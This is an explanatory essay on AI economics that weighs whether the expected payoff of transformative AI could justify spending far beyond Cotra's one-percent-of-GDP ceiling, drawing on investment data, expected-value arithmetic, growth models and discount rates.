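# Whether the expected payoff of transformative AI would justify spending far above one percent of GDP

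## The one percent ceiling and the quantities it could apply to

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, uses the term because it describes the technology's effects without specifying how it would work. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, that estimated when such AI might arrive. Her estimate depended partly on how much people would spend to build it. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest single computation would climb for a few decades, reach one percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, and then grow only as fast as that economy. This level is the spending ceiling. Some critics find a sum of that size absurd, while others object that a technology with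 so large a payoff would justify spending much more.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

Spending on AI can mean the cost of a training run or capital expenditure. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a training run is the single computation that sets them by having the model process huge amounts of data on thousands of specialized chips. The cost of a run is the cost of its computing time, whether the developer rents the chips or owns them. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI means chips, data-center buildings and power supply. A firm's capital expenditure can be many times the cost of any run, because a data center lasts for years and serves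 many training runs as well as customers' everyday requests.

### How the forecast used spending

According to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford it. She defined a transformative model as a single trained model whose effects would be on the scale of the industrial revolution once many copies of it were at work. She made six estimates of the computation required, using the human brain as her reference point. The lowest counts the processing that one brain performs between birth and the age of 32, and the highest counts all the processing by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Her distribution for the required computation spans about 22 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

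She projected three trends to estimate when someone could afford a transformative model. The computation needed would halve every two to three years as methods improved, the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and developers would spend more. These projections gave a little under a 50 percent chance that someone could afford the model by 2050. She named 2050 as her median date, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

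Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the passages in which Cotra derived her spending trend. She started from $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, which required spending to double about every six months until then. She based her 2040 figure on the finances of the largest technology firms, which held between $50 billion and $100 billion or more in cash and had market values of roughly ten times their cash. She thought a firm might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for one very promising venture, which suggested that it could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model by about 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments bring a project's total cost to roughly two to ten times that of the final run, so she settled on $100 billion for that run.

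Sources differ slightly on the doubling time that follows from this. Cotra's report and Epoch AI's summary give two years. She used two and a half in the interview, and so does Hadshar, whose post she reviewed. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, so both figures are fair roundings. The date when spending reaches the ceiling varies more with the doubling time. Cotra told Filan that spending would reach it around 2035 with a doubling time of one year, around 2050 with two and a half years, and not until 2070 with three. By then one percent of GDP would be somewhere between $800 billion and a little over $1 trillion. Once spending reaches the ceiling, she assumed it would grow by 3 percent a year, roughly the average growth rate of the United States over recent decades.

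She based the one percent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP in total, spread over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6 percent, spread over four. Those are the costs of whole projects, but she applied the one percent to the computing for a single run. By her ratio, a whole project costs two to ten times as much as the computing for one run, so a run at the ceiling would be part of a project costing 2 to 10 percent of GDP. On that reading, the ceiling is already generous compared with the two precedents.

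Cotra also considered using a share of world output, but she would then have wanted a smaller percentage because she expected people to coordinate less well across the world than within a group the size of a nation. National GDP also gave her more past projects for comparison. The obvious objection to using national GDP is that the likely spenders are multinational firms, which earn revenue worldwide. Applying the one percent ceiling to world GDP instead would raise it roughly fourfold, and those two doublings would take another four to five years on her growth path.

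A forecast of this kind needs some ceiling on spending. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, extended the growth in computing for the largest models without one and found that the cost of a single model would pass US GDP in June 2026. Assuming that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years delayed this only until May 2027. June 2026 has passed, and no training run costs anywhere near that much.

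Cotra told Filan that a ceiling of 10 percent would raise her probabilities for transformative AI mostly in the middle and later decades, because spending would not reach even one percent in the next fifteen years. As long as the price of computation and the amount needed each halve every two to three years, the price of a given training run falls tenfold in about four years. A tenfold higher ceiling would therefore bring that run forward by roughly four years at most. If those trends fade, it would bring the run forward by more.

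Her ceiling also assumes, though people often leave this out, that spenders believe they have a good shot at a wildly capable system. Without that belief, the ceiling could be far lower. Cotra admitted in the interview that she had not pinned the belief down. To improve the estimate, she would have modeled firms' incentives: how much of the profit a firm would capture, who would lend to it, and how much doubt would remain when it had to commit the money. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses a similar method and caps spending on a run at either $1 billion or $100 billion, on the ground that capital is expensive and investors are unlikely to go above $100 billion unless human-level AI has arrived or is about to.

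### What the superforecasters expected

The lowest widely cited forecasts of spending come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. A little over thirty of the superforecasters forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment. Hadshar reports that their median was $35 million for 2024, and that their forecasts for later years implied spending would double only every 8.4 years until 2050. It would then reach about $300 million, less than a thousandth of Cotra's forecast for the largest run that year.

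Many of the forecasters with lower estimates began with current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Their teams pointed out that the most expensive training runs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that large technology firms were cutting budgets, that developers were running short of text to train on, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. The forecasters with higher estimates reasoned more like Cotra, citing well-funded rivals, the chance of a national or international megaproject, and the possibility that AI would enlarge the economy so much that no fixed ceiling made sense.

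When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending contributed most to the shift. I would not give these forecasts much weight. By 2023, Epoch AI's cost estimate for a completed training run exceeded the $35 million that the superforecasters expected for 2024. They also closed their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 also looked high at the time, and in 2022 she said a fall in technology shares had made it a little less likely.

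### Four things that can be one percent of GDP

Cotra's ceiling applies to one training run. People arguing about whether AI spending is "above one percent of GDP" often mean one firm's annual investment, the whole sector's annual investment, or a government's annual appropriations instead. With US GDP at about $31.5 trillion in 2026, one percent is $315 billion, and the four quantities are very different fractions of that amount.

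Of the quantities the ceiling could apply to, the sector's spending has the best figures. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, took the capital expenditure of the five hyperscalers, the large technology firms that build most AI data centers, from their filings and forecasts.

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Share of US GDP |
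|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

So the sector passed one percent of US GDP in 2025 and is on course for more than twice that in 2026. The 2027 row is weaker evidence, because no firm had issued formal guidance for that year and Wachter and Wachter estimated the figures from contracts and lease commitments. Since the June paper, Amazon has raised its 2026 plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, "Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year", July 2026) and Alphabet has raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, "Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps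 up AI infrastructure spending yet again", July 2026). If the other three firms' plans are unchanged, the 2026 share is about 2.5 percent.

The percentages overstate AI spending in some ways and understate it in others. They compare worldwide spending with US GDP. The 2026 total is well below one percent of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion, but Cotra set her ceiling against national GDP. The percentages also include spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. If the whole 2022 total is treated as spending of that kind and subtracted, about $600 billion remains for 2026, or 1.9 percent of US GDP. However, the percentages cover only five firms. Wachter and Wachter count another $38 billion in 2025 from Elon Musk's company xAI and four smaller firms that rent out AI data centers.

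Amazon's planned investment of $220 billion in a year is below the ceiling, at about 0.7 percent of US GDP, even with its delivery network included. The plan is still striking, because Cotra expected an AI company to be able to put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project only by about 2040. The comparison is loose because she had in mind one project to train one model, whereas Amazon is building capacity for many customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have contracted for several gigawatts of its chips.

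The evidence is thinner for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covers costs up to July 2022 and finds that they grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run to date had cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra guessed for 2025, so under $100 million. If costs kept growing about threefold a year, the most expensive run would cost at most about $1 billion in mid-2025, close to Cotra's guess, and at most about $5 billion in late 2026. This extrapolates from old data, so it needs to be checked against other evidence.

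Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025, everything OpenAI did, including research, training and answering users, took 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The hyperscalers had spent $912 billion over the preceding four years. If all of that had gone into AI, and OpenAI had devoted a 15 percent share of it to one run for three months, the run would have used up less than $9 billion of equipment, assuming the equipment lasts four years. That is about 0.03 percent of US GDP. Even if OpenAI's capacity has tripled since, the run would cost less than a tenth of one percent. By both methods, the largest run costs at most a tenth of the ceiling, and probably closer to a hundredth.

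Cotra's ceiling applies to a single run, so the sector's spending of 2.4 percent of GDP does not refute her assumption. If anything, it shows how far away the ceiling is. At $9 billion, the largest run would account for a little over one percent of what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. If that proportion held, a run costing one percent of GDP would require a sector spending most of GDP. Developers could reach the ceiling only by concentrating a much larger part of the world's computing in one run. They may move some way in that direction, since Epoch AI thinks it possible that the top developers will hold a much larger share of the world's computing within a few years.

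The fourth quantity is yearly government appropriations, for which one percent of GDP is so far hypothetical. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a project that the US government starts, that pools private firms' computing, and that takes a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. It estimates that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, even allowing for limits on electric power. That is about twenty times Cotra's lowest estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model, but about one five-hundredth of the lowest of the three estimates to which she gave the most weight. Her estimates assume the methods of 2020, so with later, more efficient methods the same run would go further than this comparison suggests. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the money and political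 support are available.

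## The expected-payoff argument for spending more

Whether anyone should provide money on that scale depends on what transformative AI would be worth, which had little influence on Cotra's ceiling. In a reply to her online post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI alignment research, summarized how she had reached one percent. The Manhattan Project and Apollo suggested that a government could spend about 0.75 percent of GDP a year for four years. Since transformative AI would probably be more valuable than either project, she raised this to 1 percent a year for five years. She then assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final run, so the run comes to 1 percent of a single year's GDP. Her allowance for the higher value of transformative AI therefore raised the cost of the whole project from 3 to 5 percent of a year's GDP,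 a modest increase for a technology she expected to transform the economy.

In a reply to another commenter, Cotra sketched a more direct way to work out what a rational firm should invest. It would use estimates of the surplus a transformative model would create worldwide, the share of that surplus the firm training the model would capture, and the size of the leading firm over time. She did not do the calculation.

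### The calculation

The argument has four premises.

1. Success would create gains with a present value of *V*. The present value of future income is the sum that would be worth as much if it arrived today. *V* is net of later costs, such as the chips needed to put the model to work.
2. Whoever pays for the run keeps a share *s* of those gains.
3. The run raises the probability of success by *p*.
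4. Spending is worthwhile when its expected payoff exceeds its cost.

A run that costs *C* is therefore worth buying when

*p* × *s* × *V* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth $100 trillion, a little over three years of US GDP at its 2026 level of about $31.5 trillion. A firm that keeps 10 percent of this gains $10 trillion. If the run raises the probability of success by 10 percentage points, it is worth up to $1 trillion to the firm, or about 3.2 percent of GDP. If the firm keeps only 2 percent and the run adds only 5 points, the run is worth up to $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent. Depending on the firm's share and the added probability, the same total value can therefore justify spending about three times Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP, or only a third of it. For a firm that keeps 10 percent, a run at the ceiling, which costs $315 billion, is worthwhile only if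 it adds more than about 3 points.

A developer also has to pay for the rest of the project, so at Cotra's ratio of two to ten, a payoff of $1 trillion justifies a run of $100 billion to $500 billion. But the payoff from one run doesn't have to cover the whole data center. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, while developing an individual model will cost billions. The example's lower payoff of $100 billion would cover such a model many times over, but the hardware would have to earn the rest of its cost from other work.

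The calculation should use the probability that the spending adds, which can be much smaller than the run's total chance of success. Suppose a run costing $100 billion would have an 8 percent chance of success, and one costing $1 trillion a 10 percent chance. The extra $900 billion raises the chance by two percentage points, which is worth $200 billion to a firm that would gain $10 trillion from success. The firm should choose the cheaper run, even though the expensive one would break even if the only alternative were no run at all. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) applies the same rule in a model of the AI sector, where an owner adds capacity until the cost of one more unit equals the present value of the extra dividends. The spending ceiling therefore depends as much on how far each tenfold increase in computation raises the chance of success as on the size of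 the prize.

Some versions of the argument leave out the probability of success. In a study of whether AI scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI notes that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. It argues that if developers could build AI that effectively substitutes for human labor, investing trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that income would make economic sense. This treats success as certain, which is reasonable for the data centers and chip factories needed to put a working system to use. But a developer has to pay for a training run before knowing whether it will work, so the same reasoning supports spending much less on the run.

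### What a firm, a state and the world would count

Different funders would keep different shares of the gains. The table extends the example to the US government and to an imaginary world planner who counts everyone's gains. It assumes that Americans would receive about 30 percent of the gains, roughly the US share of world output.

| Payer | Share of the $100 trillion | Worth of a run that adds 10 points | Worth of a run that adds 5 points |
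|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, low share | 2% | $200 billion (0.6% of US GDP) | $100 billion (0.3%) |
| Firm, high share | 10% | $1 trillion (3.2%) | $500 billion (1.6%) |
| US government | 30% | $3 trillion (9.5%) | $1.5 trillion (4.8%) |
| Planner for the world | 100% | $10 trillion (32%) | $5 trillion (16%) |

A firm counts its profit, some of which may be income that rivals or displaced workers lose. A state also counts the gains to the firm's customers, while transfers between its own citizens cancel out. It counts security too, which the table omits because security has no market price. If a government believed that AI would decide a war, security could outweigh everything else.

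The table also omits the harms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* assumes that owners take the risk of an economy-wide loss as given when they choose how much capacity to install, so no owner subtracts its own contribution to that risk. A state should subtract these contributions, which can be very large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic risk could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

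He is writing about safety spending, but the same price per life applies to a training run. If a run were worth $3 trillion to the government, an added risk of about 0.09 percent of killing all 340 million or so Americans would cancel out that value. The government would also have to count any lives the technology saved, which could greatly increase the run's net value.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines whether a benevolent planner for the world would develop transformative AI. In one scenario, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction. The AI may also prove impossible to correct, in which case extinction could follow after fifty years. The planner goes ahead only if the probability of uncorrectable AI is below 1.2 percent.

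The threshold is low partly because extra consumption matters less as people get richer. With the paper's degree of risk aversion, becoming ten times richer gives roughly two-thirds of the benefit of unlimited wealth. A planner who values consumption this way would pay much less than the table suggests.

### If the same AI would arrive two years later

Suppose transformative AI would still arrive without the run, but two years later. The run's only benefit is then to bring the gains forward by two years. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, gains worth $100 trillion if they start now are worth about $86 trillion if they start in two years, a difference of about $14 trillion. The run that was worth $1 trillion to the firm is now worth $143 billion, less than half a percent of GDP. At the 3 percent rate that *The Economics of p(doom)* uses, it is worth only $57 billion.

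Epoch AI argues that reaching near-complete automation earlier could be worth a substantial portion of world output. The $14 trillion in the example is consistent with this, since it is more than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. However, the firm in the example collects only its share, and only if the run works.

Waiting also makes the run cheaper. On Cotra's trends, the price of a given run falls about tenfold in four years, so a run that costs $300 billion today would cost about $100 billion in two years. Suppose a firm would keep 10 percent of the gains and has a 10 percent chance of success whether it buys the run now or in two years. Buying now costs about $214 billion more, after discounting the later bill, but the expected value to the firm of getting the gains two years earlier is only $143 billion. The firm should therefore wait, even though a $300 billion run with a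 $1 trillion payoff easily passes the simple test. If the firm were certain of success, it should buy now, because getting the gains two years earlier would be worth $1.4 trillion to it.

### If a rival would build it instead

A firm that expects a rival to succeed if it fails has no reason to shrink the prize in this way. It either gets the $10 trillion or it doesn't, so the run is still worth $1 trillion. The run may be worth more, because a rival with transformative AI could also take some of the firm's existing business. If the firm would lose half of a $3 trillion business, the stakes rise to $11.5 trillion and the run is worth $1.15 trillion.

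For the planner, the same run is worth almost nothing because the AI arrives either way, unless one developer would get there sooner, use the technology more safely or share its benefits more widely than the other. The run's value to a government depends on where the rival is. If both firms are American, Americans get most of the gains either way. If the rival is abroad, the government could lose profits, tax revenue and military advantage. Competition can therefore make a run more attractive to a firm while removing most of its value to the world, even before counting how rivals respond to each other's spending.

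Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the firm's version of this argument in a September 2025 interview reported by Fortune (2025). He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw a higher risk in building too slowly if superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years. According to Fortune, Meta had committed at least $600 billion through 2028 to US data centers and its other domestic operations. If winning is worth $10 trillion, risking $200 billion makes sense when it raises the firm's probability of winning by at least two percentage points. That is a small increase, but a firm gets it only if its extra spending changes who wins.

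### Why a worthwhile run may go unbought

The calculation gives the most a payer should spend, but predicting what it will spend takes further assumptions about its finances and tolerance for risk. A commenter suggested to Cotra that firms might spend irrationally, perhaps from budgets for altruism or exploration. She agreed this was possible but guessed that they were more likely to spend less than the rational amount, because transformative AI could be unprecedentedly profitable while firms can raise only so much capital.

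Capital for such a bet would be hard to raise. A run that costs $1 trillion and has a 10 percent chance of returning $10 trillion breaks even on average, but the firm has a 90 percent chance of losing the whole trillion. A lender repaid only if the run succeeds would have to ask for ten dollars back for every dollar lent to break even on average. Judging a bet by its expected payoff makes sense for a funder who can make many such bets or survive losing one, and no firm could make many bets of this size.

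Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar reason when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why the company doesn't buy more computing capacity if human-level AI is imminent. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If that continued, revenue could pass $1 trillion, and the company could in theory commit a similar sum to data centers. But Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that if it bought that much capacity and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He prefers to risk having too little capacity to meet demand.

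The Decoder reports that Amodei also expects a delay, possibly of years, between a breakthrough and the revenue from it. At an 8 percent discount rate, a three-year delay reduces the present value of success by only about a fifth, but it would bankrupt a firm that owes $1 trillion a year for computing. The larger purchase might still pay off if revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, but it isn't a reasonable bet for a company that could not survive losing it.

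*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Cotra's guess. In its model, a platform slightly better than the others captures a disproportionate share of the market, so firms invest as much as they can in their AI, and for most the investment doesn't pay off. The paper cites Google, whose planned AI investment of $185 billion for 2026 exceeded its 2025 cash flow of $165 billion. But heavy spending alone can't show which account is right, because a firm with a worthwhile project and too little capital would also spend up to the limit of its means, as Cotra expected.

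Predictions based on company budgets can also be wrong. Shah thought Cotra's spending figures were closer to upper bounds than to predictions. A $1 billion training run by 2025 could imply a $10 billion project, and he found that remarkably high because it was about 10 percent of Google's research budget over four years. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $91 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 alone. That money paid for much more than one project, but it shows how quickly a firm's budget can change once its managers believe in the payoff.

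A state may also turn down a project that would benefit its citizens in total. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an explosion of output from AI in which households own too little of the AI capital to share in the gains, so they may veto development that is efficient for society as a whole. In one example, household consumption falls to half its earlier level. If the government taxes the AI owners' consumption at 30 percent and gives households the proceeds, their consumption rises to 3.5 times its earlier level, even though more than a quarter of the revenue is wasted. Voters who doubt that a government would make those transfers have good reason to oppose a project that would make their country much richer.

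## What automating most human labor would be worth

The $100 trillion prize in those examples was a round number. Estimates of the real one usually start from what the world pays its workers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put worldwide labor compensation at about $50 trillion a year, a little below the $60 trillion that Epoch AI used in its study of scaling. If AI did all of this work and its owners collected $50 trillion every year, they would receive $100 trillion in two years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $50 trillion a year forever is worth $625 trillion today.

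The payoff could still be well below or well above the wage bill. The wage bill is the price of human work multiplied by the amount of it, and AI would change both.

### How prices and output would move

Suppose AI can do a job for a tenth of the current wage, and several firms sell such AI. Competition pushes the price toward that cost, so employers pay about a tenth of what they pay now. Workers who want to keep the job have to accept lower pay too. If this happened in every job, and employers bought no more work than before, AI firms would collect $5 trillion a year instead of $50 trillion, and their customers would keep the other $45 trillion.

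The wage bill is also a poor measure of what the world would gain. If AI replaced every worker and nothing else changed, the world would produce what it produces now. The $50 trillion in wages would go to the owners of AI and their customers instead of workers, and humanity would gain only free time. The world gets richer when AI adds to the work people already do or frees them for other work.

Automating most human labor could add a great deal to output, because developers can create more AI workers by building more chips, while the number of human workers is roughly fixed. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. The model separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. Growth stops if the amount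 of bottleneck work stops growing, but it can continue with a fixed amount of supplementary work. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. From then on, output grows as fast as computing power, and nobody's wage can exceed the cost of the computation that would do the same job. Average wages still end up higher than before AI, but their share of total income falls toward zero. Today's total wages would be a tiny fraction of that economy's output.

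Automating most human labor would require building a lot more computing capacity. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates for the human brain of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computers could match the computation of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Capacity has grown since, and software may do many jobs with much less computation than a brain uses. But *V*, the prize in the payoff calculation, is what remains after subtracting the cost of the chips needed to run the model, and that cost could be a large part of the gain.

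### The Baumol effect

Tasks that only people can do may limit the gains from automating everything else. Under the Baumol effect, when some activities become much more productive, their prices fall and the economy spends a growing share of its income on the activities that haven't improved.

In a hypothetical economy that makes only houses, each house takes 100 hours of desk work and 200 hours of building. People work 300 million hours a year, so they complete a million houses. AI then starts doing the desk work for free. If the desk workers retire, the builders still complete a million houses a year. If all the desk workers retrain as builders, the economy completes 1.5 million. After that, further improvements in desk-work AI add no houses, and the whole price of a house goes to builders.

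In practice, an economy can partly make up for scarce building work, for example with cleverer designs. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is zero, every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as the houses do. When it is one or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of any other.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while the output of all the others stayed the same. If the improved tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output grows by a factor of

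1 / (1 − *s*), raised to the power *σ* / (1 − *σ*)

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if *σ* is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. They estimate that work a person could do remotely with a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by a little under 20 percent if *σ* is 0.3.

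This calculation resembles the case where displaced desk workers retire. If the economy divides evenly into desk labor, other labor and capital, and every displaced desk worker moves into other labor, output rises by nearly 50 percent instead. That is a large gain for an economy that normally grows 2 percent a year, but it happens only once and is much smaller than the gain from an industrial revolution.

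### The low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He finds that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

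Acemoglu's view has hardly changed since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that his current estimate is about 0.55 percent, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks and GDP rising by 1 to 1.5 percent. Those figures imply that AI cuts the cost of the affected tasks by only about 11 percent. Acemoglu thinks most studies of AI and productivity overstate the gains because they test easy, well-defined tasks, which are a small part of what people do at work.

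If AI gradually raised world output by 1 percent over ten years and the gain then lasted forever, it would be worth about $9 trillion today at an 8 percent discount rate. If AI suppliers together kept a tenth of that, they would get about $900 billion. The five hyperscalers are forecast to spend $755 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 alone, so the current boom is very hard to justify on Acemoglu's numbers.

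But he isn't estimating the value of transformative AI. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can, and he doubts that such AI is near. That amounts to giving success a low probability over the next decade, which is compatible with an enormous payoff if success does come.

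Other economists have applied similar methods to current AI and found larger effects. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. *AI and the global economy*, a 2026 Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, puts the median of the published estimates at about 0.5 points a year, or roughly 5 percent over a decade.

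The data from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In a survey of executives that the Stanford economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton in 2026, 91 percent reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to add a total of 2.25 percent to sales over the next three years.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, and attributes the acceleration to AI. If he is right, AI added more in one year than Acemoglu expects in ten. However, output per worker also rises when firms buy more equipment, and they bought a great deal in 2025. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review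 of the research, Imas also sees signs of AI's effect in the newest national figures, after finding none in earlier ones.

### The case for growth above 20 percent a year

The case for much faster growth depends on a feedback loop. AI workers produce output, part of that output buys chips, and the chips run more AI workers. Epoch AI's GATE model, a simulation of the world economy in which the optimal investment in AI is trillions of dollars a year, includes this loop. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of them.

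In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

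Jones and Tonetti also include a feedback loop in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas. When they assume that AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. When they assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks.

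Part of the gap comes from the elasticity of substitution. GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Putting both values into their formula shows how much this difference matters when automation is nearly complete.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive | Output if 95 percent does |
|---|---|---|
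| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.2 times today's | 3.6 times today's |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| About 0.6 (GATE) | 1.9 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Potlogea and Ho found that GATE usually still produced large accelerations within five years at much lower elasticities, so the elasticity can't explain the whole difference. The rest comes mostly from how quickly AI takes over tasks and the AI workforce grows.

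Neither side has good evidence on speed. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in the US private sector, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the tool overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two. GATE leaves out the time firms need to adopt new technology and the robots needed for manual work, and both omissions make its projected growth too fast.

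The argument since then has mostly been about these bottlenecks. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to the weight economists give them. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) calls an acceleration distinctly possible but expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. Conversable Economist's summary of that essay, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), puts the wait at a decade or two. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation sooner than Jones does.

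### Why a dollar in a rich future is worth less today

If the gains come that late, their present value depends heavily on the discount rate. At a rate *r*, a dollar that arrives in *t* years is worth 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, and the present value is the sum of the discounted gains from every year. If the gains start at *G* a year and grow at a steady rate *g*, that sum is *G* / (*r* − *g*). The formula works only when *g* is less than *r*. At a discount rate of 8 percent, gains that grow by 20 percent a year forever have an infinite present value, which would justify any amount of spending.

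The mistake is to keep the rate at 8 percent in an economy that grows so fast. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to give up money now for money later, so they demand a higher return. Economists describe this with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*

Here *ρ* is how much people prefer the present for its own sake, and *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. In his study of safety spending, Jones uses 1 percent for *ρ* and 2 for *γ*. A *γ* of 2 means that doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter.

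With those values and the usual 2 percent growth, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 61 cents today. If consumption grows by 30 percent a year, people will be almost 14 times richer by then, and the same dollar is worth half a cent. The discount rate rises from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. (At growth this fast the Ramsey rule is only approximate, and gives 61 percent.)

If a firm's profits start at $1 trillion and grow by 30 percent a year for ten years, they are worth about $24 trillion today at a discount rate of 8 percent, but only about $2.3 trillion at 70 percent. An estimate that combines explosive growth with an ordinary interest rate can therefore overstate the payoff tenfold. But the higher rate applies only to people who share in the growth. A future dollar may be worth more than a dollar today to someone who has lost their wages to AI.

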